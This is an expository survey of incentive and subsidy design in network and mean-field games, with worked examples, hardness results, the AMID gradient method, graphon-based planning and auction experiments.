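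Suppose that only the first of the two friends has any initial incentive, so h = (1, 0). This is an equal mixture of the two patterns, for which α is 4 and 4/9. With m = 6, the planner increases the "both up" part by 200 percent and the other part by 8 percent. This raises the first person's incentive by 1.04 and the second's by 0.96, and costs about 2. The planner thus gives the two almost equal increases, despite their different initial incentives.

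If b is negative, as when one firm's investment leads its competitors to invest less, the ranking reverses. With b = −0.5, the two friends' multipliers are 2/3 for "both up" and 2 for "one up, one down". The planner then does best to encourage some people and discourage their neighbours.

With a large budget, the planner can forget about the starting incentives and put everything into the top pattern. Galeotti and colleagues prove that, for positive b, the optimal welfare is then less than 1 + ε times the result if

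C > (2/ε) · (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))² · Σ h_i²,

where α₁ and α₂ are the two largest values of α. For the two friends and a loss of 1 percent, C has to be about 3 times the sum of squared starting incentives. If α₂ were 90 percent of α₁, it would have to be 16,200 times that sum. The two values are close when the network consists of separate communities with few links between them. Each community then has a strong pattern of its own, and the starting incentives determine which one the planner should favour.

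### The assumptions that make this easy

Influence must shrink from round to round, so bλ must lie between −1 and 1 for every eigenvalue λ. This guarantees a single equilibrium, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide. If the two friends had b = 1, each extra hour of study by one would lead the other to study an extra hour, without end.

Efforts must also be free to take any value, including negative ones. If they can't fall below zero, the response has a kink wherever someone's effort reaches zero, and the complementarity conditions return. The restriction makes no difference when b and all the incentives are positive, because everyone's effort is then positive.

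The form of the objective and the budget matters just as much. The planner maximizes a convex function, which can have many local optima. But the problem splits into separate pieces because welfare and cost are both sums of squares, and a sum of squares has the same value whether it is computed person by person or pattern by pattern. Galeotti and colleagues extend their approach to asymmetric networks and other costs, though the formulas are less tidy. They also show that a planner who knows only the average of each person's starting incentive can use the averages in place of the true values if its subsidies shift incentives by fixed amounts.

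### Subsidies that are all or nothing

Now suppose a university can pay for 300 tutors, and a student either gets a tutor or doesn't. A tutor gives a student an incentive of 1, and everyone else's incentive is 0. Let every friendship have strength 1. If b is very small, total welfare is roughly

150 + 2b · (number of friendships among the tutored students),

since all the other terms contain b² or higher powers. The best plan therefore picks the 300 students with the most friendships among them. If the university has 300 students who are all friends with one another, they have 44,850 friendships, and no other kind of group has as many. A fast algorithm for placing any number of tutors could therefore find large groups of mutual friends, which is NP-hard.

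The people and their responses are the same as before, so the hardness comes entirely from the yes-or-no rule. Dropping the rule relaxes the program back to the eigenvector problem, which shows that welfare can't exceed 150·α₁.

### Actions that are all or nothing

The problem can also become hard when the agents' own choices are yes or no. *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) studies people who each own one part of a shared system and either repair it or do nothing.

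Suppose a system needs two parts, each with a different owner and each working with probability 0.5. A repair costs the owner 0.3 and ensures that the part works, and a system failure costs each owner 1. If neither repairs, each expects to lose 0.75. An owner who repairs alone pays 0.3 and faces a failure half the time, for an expected total of 0.8. If both repair, each pays 0.3. Neither repairing and both repairing are therefore equilibria. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.05 to one owner removes the worse equilibrium, because that owner then repairs whatever the other does, which makes repairing the other's best choice too.

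Deciding whom to subsidise is NP-hard when the system has many parts. Balcan and colleagues prove this by reduction from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices in a graph that includes at least one end of every edge. In their construction, each vertex represents an owner with a broken part. A repair costs 1, and a system failure costs each owner 1. The system works only if at least one end of every edge has a repaired part.

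1. If nobody repairs, nobody has a reason to start, because a repair costs 1 and saves its owner at most 1.
2. In every other equilibrium, the owners who repair form a cover that would fail if any of them stopped.
3. Suppose the planner pays each owner in a smallest cover slightly more than 1 for repairing. They repair whatever the others do, and nobody else needs to. The total cost, including the subsidies, is the lowest possible.
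4. Suppose the planner subsidises fewer owners than that. Even if they all repair, some edge still has two broken ends. It is then an equilibrium for everyone else to do nothing, and the system fails.

The planner can therefore guarantee the best outcome with k subsidies exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. In a graph with a hub and four spokes, for example, subsidising the owner at the hub is enough. If the planner instead subsidises an owner at the end of a spoke, that owner may repair while the other four do nothing, and the system fails.

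Repairs achieve nothing here until the cover is complete, whereas in the linear-quadratic game every small subsidy has a proportional effect. Balcan and colleagues also prove that the planner's problem is NP-hard when the limit is on total money instead of the number of recipients and the system must work in every equilibrium.

A planner who manages many similar systems can learn from earlier ones. Balcan and colleagues show that a polynomial number of sample games is enough to find subsidies that are nearly optimal on average for new games of the same kind. The planner must still solve the hard problem for the samples, but not for each new game.

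### Paying for part of a link

A planner can sometimes avoid the computational hardness by paying part of a cost instead of all of it. *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2018) studies users who each want a connection to a central point and share the cost of each link equally with everyone else who uses it.

Suppose two households, U and V, need water. A pipe from the main to either household costs 1, and a pipe between them costs 0.8. The cheapest network runs from the main to U and on to V, for a total of 1.8. But V would have to pay half of the first pipe and all of the second, or 1.3, and would rather build its own pipe to the main for 1. A subsidy of 0.3 on the second pipe is enough to keep V in the shared network. A planner who can only pay for whole pipes has to spend at least 0.8.

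Once the planner has chosen the network, it knows how many users share each link, so each user's bill is linear in the subsidies, both on the assigned route and on any alternative. A linear program can then find the cheapest partial subsidies that make the network an equilibrium. When every node other than the central point has one user, the cheapest network is a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects everybody. Augustine and colleagues prove that subsidies worth 37 percent of the tree's cost are always enough to make it an equilibrium, and that some networks need that much.

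If the planner must pay for each link in full or not at all, some networks need 61 percent. Approximating the lowest necessary spending within any factor is also NP-hard in this case. If the planner has a fixed budget and must choose both the network and the subsidies, the problem is NP-hard even when partial subsidies are allowed.

### Planning without a map of the network

The eigenvector method requires the planner to know who influences whom, and such data are expensive to collect. Parise and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Graphon Games*, cite an estimate that mapping the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. They propose a method for large networks that doesn't require these data.

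Their method treats the real network as a random sample from a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the probability of a link between a person of type x and a person of type y. Types are numbers between 0 and 1 and can stand for communities or places. (If W is constant, everyone has the same chance of a link with everyone else, and in a large population each person responds only to the average.) Each person now responds to the sum of their neighbours' efforts divided by the population N, so that influence doesn't grow without limit as N rises. The planner proceeds as follows:

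1. Solve the problem for an infinite population in which W describes how strongly each type influences each other type. This gives a subsidy for every type.
2. Give each real person the subsidy for their type.
3. Multiply all the subsidies by a common factor so that they use up the budget exactly.

In one of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, three quarters of the people belong to one community and the rest to another. Two people have a link with probability 0.8 if they share a community and 0.1 if they don't. Everybody has a private incentive of 1, and b is 0.8. Let s and t be the efforts in the large and the small community. In the infinite population,

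s = 1 + 0.8 · (0.8 · 0.75 · s + 0.1 · 0.25 · t),
t = 1 + 0.8 · (0.1 · 0.75 · s + 0.8 · 0.25 · t).

The solution is s = 1.97 and t = 1.33. Two equations are enough for a town of any size. The planner's problem also reduces to one variable per community. In the top pattern, each member of the large community gets 5.4 times the subsidy of a member of the small one, so a planner with a very large budget would spend about 99 percent of it on the large community. A planner who maximizes total welfare may therefore neglect a minority simply because it is small.

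### How much accuracy the planner gives up

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ/N, average welfare falls short of the optimum for the real network by at most a constant times

(log(N²/δ)/N)^(1/4).

This holds for any positive δ up to about 0.37. It requires that influence die out as before, and that W, the starting incentives and the best subsidies all change gradually with type, apart from a limited number of jumps. The bound shrinks slowly as the population grows. With δ = 0.1, it is only about 8 times smaller for ten million people than for a thousand. The basic theorem also assumes that the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population, but an extension of the convergence results allows slower growth, as long as it is faster than log N.

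An earlier version of the work, *Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018), gives a bound that shrinks faster, roughly like the square root of (log N)/N. But that bound compares two planners who both put their whole budget into the top pattern, one using the graphon and the other the real network, so it doesn't measure how far either is from the optimum.

To use the graphon method, the planner needs to know everyone's type and have an estimate of W. For communities, the planner can estimate W by asking a sample of people how many of their contacts belong to each community, without asking for names. Parise and Ozdaglar cite estimates for villages in the Indian state of Karnataka that such questions cost 70 to 80 percent less than mapping the full network.

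They tested the method on 80 simulated villages with four communities each. The planner had a census of everybody's community, current effort and private incentive, and 10 percent of the people answered the questions about their contacts. The table shows the average gain in welfare compared with splitting the budget equally:

| People per village | Best plan for the exact network | Graphon plan | Top eigenvector of the exact network |
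|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| 600 | 23.0% | 20.8% | 4.5% |
| 1,200 | not computed | 20.6% | 2.8% |

The graphon plan achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain, although people had only about 20 contacts on average. Targeting by the top eigenvector did much worse despite using the full map, and in some villages it did worse than an equal split. This fits Galeotti and colleagues' condition on the budget, because the four communities had few links between them and the budget was modest.

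The problem for the exact network isn't NP-hard in the linear-quadratic case, but it grows with the population and so becomes slow to solve. The graphon method's main advantages are therefore that it needs less data and solves a smaller problem.

### Unknown link probabilities and games over time

The planner may not know W or even the right communities. Klopp and Noskov (2025), in *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation*, consider a planner who sees one network and has to estimate W from it. They prove that using an estimate instead of the true W lowers welfare by at most

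4b · D · (H + B)/(1 − bλ)³.

D is the largest factor by which the difference between the two graphons can amplify a pattern, H measures the starting incentives, B is the budget, and λ is the larger of the two graphons' top eigenvalues. The bound grows quickly as the game approaches runaway influence. Its last factor is 8 when bλ is 0.5 and 1,000 when bλ is 0.9.

By this measure, the observed network is about as accurate an estimate as any, but it has about as many patterns as people. Klopp and Noskov therefore keep only the patterns whose eigenvalues are large in absolute value and treat the rest as noise. This makes the planner's problem much smaller, though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A planner could also estimate W from one moderately large network and use that estimate to plan for another that is too big to analyse directly.

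Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, extend the method to games over time, in which people's incentives fluctuate at random and the planner adjusts its subsidies as they do. The existence of a best plan is harder to prove here, because a plan is now a whole path of subsidies for every person. They prove that, under their conditions, there is exactly one pair of plan and behaviour in which each is the best response to the other. They also show that this plan is nearly optimal in large finite networks, with explicit error bounds. In the linear-quadratic case, the eigenvectors separate the problem as before, and within each pattern the best subsidy follows the random path of the starting incentives, scaled up or down.

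## Designing incentives for thousands of interchangeable agents

The graphon method gives a different subsidy to each type of agent. If all agents have the same type, one strategy can describe the whole population, and the planner's problem no longer grows with the number of agents.

A thousand drivers choosing between two roads have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of choices. But if the drivers are interchangeable and care only about congestion, each needs to know only the share of drivers on each road.

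A mean-field game is the limit of such a game with infinitely many agents. It consists of one representative agent and a population distribution L, which gives the share of agents in each situation and what they do there. No single agent can change L. A strategy π and a distribution L form a mean-field equilibrium if

1. π is a best reply to L, and
2. L is the distribution that results when everybody uses π.

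Let θ stand for everything the planner sets. The planner's problem is then:

choose θ to maximize g(θ, L), where π and L form a mean-field equilibrium given θ.

A Wardrop equilibrium is the special case in which each agent makes a single choice. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) studies games that last several rounds. In one game, people walking along a beach want to be near a bar in the middle but away from the crowd, and the planner reduces crowding by setting a price for each spot.

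### How the error shrinks as the population grows

In a finite population, the shares fluctuate. Suppose N drivers face a toll of 1/2 on road B of the opening example, and each takes B with probability 1/2. The share on B typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.05 with 100 drivers and by 0.005 with 10,000, so the error falls in proportion to 1/√N.

Corecco and colleagues prove that this rate holds in general. If N agents all use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, no agent can gain more than a constant times 1/√N by deviating, and the planner's objective falls short of its mean-field value by at most a constant times 1/√N. The theorem requires that rewards, movements and the planner's objective change gradually with the distribution, and that agents move independently of one another, given the current crowd. It therefore doesn't cover shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a sudden storm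 that drives everybody off the beach.

The true error can be much smaller than the bound. On the two roads, a driver who always took road A would save only 1/(4N) hours on average, which is 9 seconds with 100 drivers. The average journey is longer than the mean-field prediction by the same amount.

But the constant can be huge. With 10 positions, 3 possible moves and a million agents, the bound on the expected error in the distribution is about 0.04 in the first round. If each round can double an existing error, the bound after ten more rounds is 2,047 times as large, which is too large to be useful because the shares add up to 1. The theorem also does not cover other equilibria of the finite game, in which agents might use different strategies.

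### The slope of an equilibrium

The mean-field limit makes the agents' problem smaller, but the planner still has to search over θ, which may contain thousands of numbers. Most methods follow the gradient of the planner's objective, which is hard to compute because it depends on how the equilibrium changes with θ.

For a smooth game, the slope follows from the equilibrium conditions. Let x be the planner's setting, y the agents' choices, f(x, y) the planner's cost and g_i the cost of agent i. Let V(x, y) be the list of each agent's own slope, ∂g_i/∂y_i. At an equilibrium that isn't at the edge of the permitted choices, V(x, y) = 0. If the planner changes x slightly, y has to move so that V stays at zero. With H_x and H_y for the tables of derivatives of V, this means

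H_x + H_y · dy/dx = 0, so dy/dx = −H_y⁻¹ · H_x.

The slope of the planner's total cost F is therefore

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x − ∂f/∂y · H_y⁻¹ · H_x.

In the game between friends with linked efforts, H_y is I − bG and H_x is −I, so the formula gives dy/dx = (I − bG)⁻¹, the same multiplier as before.

The formula needs H_y to be invertible. The usual assumption is strong monotonicity, which means that for some μ above zero and any two sets of choices y and y′,

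(V(x, y′) − V(x, y)) · (y′ − y) ≥ μ · |y′ − y|².

If y and y′ were both equilibria, the left side would be zero and they would have to be equal, so strong monotonicity rules out multiple equilibria. It also limits the size of H_y⁻¹ to at most 1/μ, so a small change in the planner's setting can't make the equilibrium jump. For the two friends, μ is 1 − b, and the assumption fails at b = 1, where their influence on each other grows without bound.

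Even under this assumption, following the slope leads only to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point can be a poor local optimum, and none of the gradient methods below has a guaranteed approximation ratio.

### Differentiating through the agents' updates

In the auctions that Corecco and colleagues study, a strategy consists of about 40,000 probabilities, so the table H_y would have about 1.6 billion entries. Their algorithm, Adjoint Mean-Field Incentive Design (AMID), avoids building the table by differentiating through the steps that compute the equilibrium.

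The algorithm first has to smooth out the kinks that appear when agents stop using an option. It does this by adding τ times the entropy of an agent's choice to the agent's reward. Entropy measures randomness, so agents now use every option at least occasionally, and better options more often. On the two roads, the share p on road B then satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − p − t)/τ.

As τ shrinks, p approaches 1 − t, the old equilibrium. With z for the left side, the agents can find this equilibrium by repeating the update

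new z = (1 − ητ)·z + η·(1 − p − t),

where η is the step size. The rule is a form of online mirror descent, a standard way to compute mean-field equilibria.

Now take t = 1/2, τ = 1/2 and η = 1, and start at z = 0. The drivers are already at equilibrium, with p = 1/2. Differentiating the equilibrium condition gives dp/dt = −1/3. Differentiating the updates gives:

| Number of updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
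|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of dp/dt | −0.250 | −0.313 | −0.328 | −0.332 |

Each update shrinks the error by a factor of 4. Although p is correct from the start, the slope takes a few updates to reflect how drivers react to one another.

With 200,000 planner parameters, it would be far too slow to carry a separate slope forward for each one. AMID therefore works backwards:

1. Run T updates of the agents' strategy.
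2. Compute how the planner's objective depends on the final strategy.
3. Go back through the updates one at a time, working out how the objective depends on each earlier strategy and adding up the direct effects of θ along the way.
4. Adjust θ using the resulting slope, and start again.

The backward pass needs the earlier strategies. AMID can save memory by storing only about √T of them and recomputing the rest as needed. For T = 400, that means storing every twentieth strategy.

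Corecco and colleagues prove that the slope from T updates approaches the true slope as T grows, provided that the updates converge for all nearby θ and that the agents' values respond smoothly to changes in strategy, with a strength below τ. On the two roads this strength is p(1 − p) = 1/4, so τ = 1/2 is large enough. Their auction experiments use τ = 0.001. At that value the two roads would violate the condition, but their updates would still converge with small steps, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the experiments, they check convergence by measuring how much an agent could still gain by deviating.

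A large τ has a drawback too, because it changes the problem. With τ = 1/2, drivers react less to the toll on road B, and the toll that raises the most revenue is about 1.06 instead of 1/2.

### Selling to a large number of bidders

Auctions don't meet the conditions of the 1/√N theorem. One bidder can win at another's expense, so bidders don't move independently. A tiny change in a bid can also turn a loss into a win.

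Suppose there are enough goods for 30 percent of the bidders, 20 percent bid more than 60, and 40 percent bid exactly 60. As the number of bidders grows, the probability that a bid of 60 wins approaches (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1/4, because random fluctuations become small compared with the 40 percent who bid exactly 60.

Now suppose instead that there are enough items for exactly half the bidders. One bidder bids 60, and each of the others independently bids above 60 with probability 1/2 and never exactly 60. In the limit, a bid of 60 never wins. But in a finite auction, however large, there is almost a 1/2 chance that fewer than half the bidders bid above 60, and the bidder at 60 then gets a leftover item.

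Corecco and colleagues prove the 1/√N rate for auctions with several rounds, provided this exact coincidence doesn't occur. Entropy rules it out by ensuring that at least some bidders make each possible bid. In general, the constant in this rate may still grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

In the main experiment, bidders with 100 possible valuations compete over four rounds for a stock of goods large enough to supply 80 percent of the bidders. In each round, a neural network with about 200,000 parameters takes the bids and the remaining stock as input and outputs how many items to sell and what winners pay at each bid level. The planner trains this network with AMID, using 400 updates of the bidders' strategy for each gradient. A thousand training steps take six minutes on one graphics processor.

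The trained network earned substantially more than a first-price auction, in which the highest bidders win and pay what they bid. AMID also beat three methods that estimate improvements by trying random changes to the parameters. The gains over the first-price auction were much smaller when the seller had to fix the rules without seeing the bids. It is unclear how much of the gain requires a neural network, because the comparison didn't include a first-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price, which is a simpler and well-known way to raise revenue.

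Simulated revenue was already very close to the predicted limit in auctions with only about 100 bidders. In another test, 999 bidders in a first-price auction followed the equilibrium strategy, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm failed to find a better strategy for the one remaining bidder.

The backward pass also saved a great deal of memory:

| Rounds in the auction | Memory for ordinary backpropagation | Memory for AMID |
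|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,760 MiB | 560 MiB |
| 10 | 8,746 MiB | 586 MiB |
| 25 | 16,960 MiB | 826 MiB |
| 50 | did not run | 1,076 MiB |

### Slopes without second derivatives

Both ways of computing the slope use second derivatives of the agents' costs. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, propose a method for several followers that uses only first derivatives. In each round it does the following:

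1. Compute the followers' approximate equilibrium z for the current x.
2. Find the y that minimizes f(x, y) + λ · Σ (g_i(x, y_i, z) − g_i(x, z)). In the first g_i, follower i plays y_i and the others stay at z.
3. Differentiate this expression with respect to x, holding y and z fixed, and move x against the slope.
4. Increase λ.

The sum is the followers' total loss if each moved alone from z to y. A large λ keeps y close to z, and the small gap between them provides information that would otherwise require second derivatives. For example, suppose a single follower minimizes (y − x)²/2 and the planner minimizes y. The follower picks z = x, and step 2 gives y = x − 1/λ. The slope in step 3 is λ · (x − y) = 1, which is correct because the follower's choice rises one for one with x.

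Niu and colleagues state that, for strongly monotone and smooth games with k followers, the method needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to k²/ε^(6+α), for any small positive α, to reach a point with a slope of at most ε. Halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by at least 64. For a single lower-level problem, they cite first-derivative methods whose iteration count grows only like 1/ε^1.75.

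However, the update in step 3 is wrong when followers influence one another, because it treats z as fixed. In the example of the two friends with b = 0.5, suppose the planner raises both incentives by x, at a cost of x²/2, to increase their total effort. Each friend's effort rises by 2x, so the planner gains 4x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 4. The method includes only the friends' direct responses, so it uses 2 instead of 4 for the rate at which total effort rises. It therefore stops at x = 2, where the true slope of the planner's gain is still 2. Because the game is strongly monotone, this example contradicts the stated guarantee. The update is correct for a single follower or for followers who don't affect one another. Otherwise it needs a term for how z changes with x, which the method was designed to avoid computing.

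### Two earlier ways around the hierarchy

Two groups tried to reduce the two levels to one in 2023. *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2023) does this with a penalty. It studies continuous time, where each agent's state drifts and fluctuates at random. The equilibrium is awkward to simulate because the state runs forward from a known start, while the agent's expected remaining cost runs backward from a known terminal cost.

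One solution is to guess the agent's expected cost at the start and how it responds to random shocks, then simulate forward in time. At every moment, the simulated agents take the action that would be best if the guess were right. If the guess is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4 by the end, the terminal cost should be 6. If it is actually 7, the guess was off by 1. If the predicted and actual terminal costs agree in every random scenario, the agents are playing a mean-field equilibrium.

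The planner now chooses its policy and the guesses together to minimize its own cost plus ν times a penalty for the mismatch. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that if the planner solves the penalized problems almost optimally as ν grows, any policy the solutions approach is almost optimal for the original problem. They assume that every permitted policy leads to exactly one equilibrium.

In practice, neural networks represent the policy and the guesses, and a simulated population of N agents replaces the infinite one. For agents with one or two state variables, the bound on the resulting error in the penalized cost shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many simulated agents. Halving the bound on the error from discrete time steps takes 4 times as many steps. These bounds don't guarantee that training finds the best networks.

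Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints*, instead enclosed the planner's optimum between two easier problems. They started from Stackelberg's two firms, where the leader earns 18 by moving first, 16 if both firms choose at once, and 36 if it can dictate the rival's output. To narrow the gap between 16 and 36, they let the rival adjust its output in T small steps towards its best reply. In one problem, both firms choose at once but the leader anticipates the T steps. In the other, the leader dictates the rival's starting output, and the rival then takes T steps. In the units of the earlier example, the leader's profits are:

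| Steps T | Leader anticipates T steps | Leader dictates the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 36.00 |
| 1 | 17.85 | 21.60 |
| 2 | 17.99 | 18.72 |
| 3 | 18.00 | 18.14 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 18.03 |

The leader can make the choice in the middle column, and the right-hand column limits how much better any other choice could be. The planner can use the two together to certify that a solution is good, which a gradient method alone doesn't allow. But the right-hand bound is valid only if the planner finds the global optimum of the right-hand problem, which may not be convex. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the two columns closes exponentially fast in T if the followers' game is strongly monotone and the planner's cost, with the equilibrium substituted in, is strongly convex. Strong convexity rules out local optima that aren't global, which are the main difficulty in most planning problems.

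The starting point also matters if the followers have several equilibria. In one such test, the method found a nearly optimal choice at T = 1 when each run began from the previous solution, but a large gap remained even at T = 70 when every run began from the same point.

Later work has mostly returned to differentiating through the agents' updates, first for congestion games and then, with AMID, for mean-field games. Corecco and colleagues list the penalty method among the earlier approaches that handle large populations but not auctions.

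### One network for many games

AMID trains a new set of rules for each problem, whereas *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) presents a single network trained to propose incentives for a whole class of games. The method addresses variety among games rather than large populations. The experiments use two-player games with up to 16 actions per player, and the running time grows with the size of the full payoff table, which limits the number of players.

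In such games, the Nash equilibria can form separate pieces that appear and vanish as the planner changes the payoffs, so the planner may have no gradient to follow. The method therefore uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players. In each game, the equilibria of either kind form a convex set. The method allows a player to gain up to 0.01 by deviating and selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy. This equilibrium is unique and differentiable at almost all payoffs.

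This choice lies towards the middle of the set, between the optimistic and pessimistic choices. It doesn't rely on the players picking the equilibrium that suits the planner best, but it also doesn't protect the planner against the worst one.

Computing this equilibrium exactly at every training step would be slow, so a second, already trained network predicts it. The planner's network learns by differentiating through the prediction. Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and then recomputed the equilibria with an exact solver:

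| Task and measure | Type of equilibrium | With predicted equilibria | With exact equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: change in the payer's payoff (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Taxes on computing jobs: change in the busiest machine's running time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |
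| Designing a game to produce given behaviour: distance from the target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

On the last task, a game that made all actions equally likely would have a distance of 0.4, so the network did well by either measure. The contracts were less convincing, since with exact correlated equilibria 48 percent left the payer worse off than offering nothing. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the planner's network may have learned to exploit errors in the predictions, and that training both networks together could help. The contracts were also far from locally optimal. Under coarse correlated equilibria, a simple local search from them raised the average gain from 0.20 to 0.52.

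### Steering a population that is still learning

All these methods choose permanent rules and assume the agents have settled into an equilibrium. A planner can also use temporary payments to steer agents while they are still learning, which is useful when a game has both good and bad equilibria.

Suppose a large population uses two messaging apps, A and B, and a share *a* of people use A. App A is worth 2*a* to each of its users, and B is worth 1 − *a*. When everybody uses B, each person gets 1 and nobody wants to switch alone, although each would get 2 if everybody used A. The planner can pay users of A slightly more than 1 − 3*a*, which is B's advantage over A. As people gradually move to A, this payment falls. Once a third of the population has moved, A is at least as attractive as B without any payment, and the planner can stop paying soon afterwards. The spending rate, about *a*(1 −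 3*a*) per person in the population, never needs to exceed 1/12 by much.

Researchers first studied steering in games with a limited number of learners. Corecco and colleagues credit Leo Widmer, Jiawei Huang and Niao He with extending it to mean-field games in 2025, for no-regret learners and a planner who is uncertain about the game. In the example, a planner who underestimates the value of app B because of this uncertainty will pay too little, and nobody will move. Finding the best plan against learners is NP-hard in general, but the planner here only needs one that gets a little more than a third of the population to switch.
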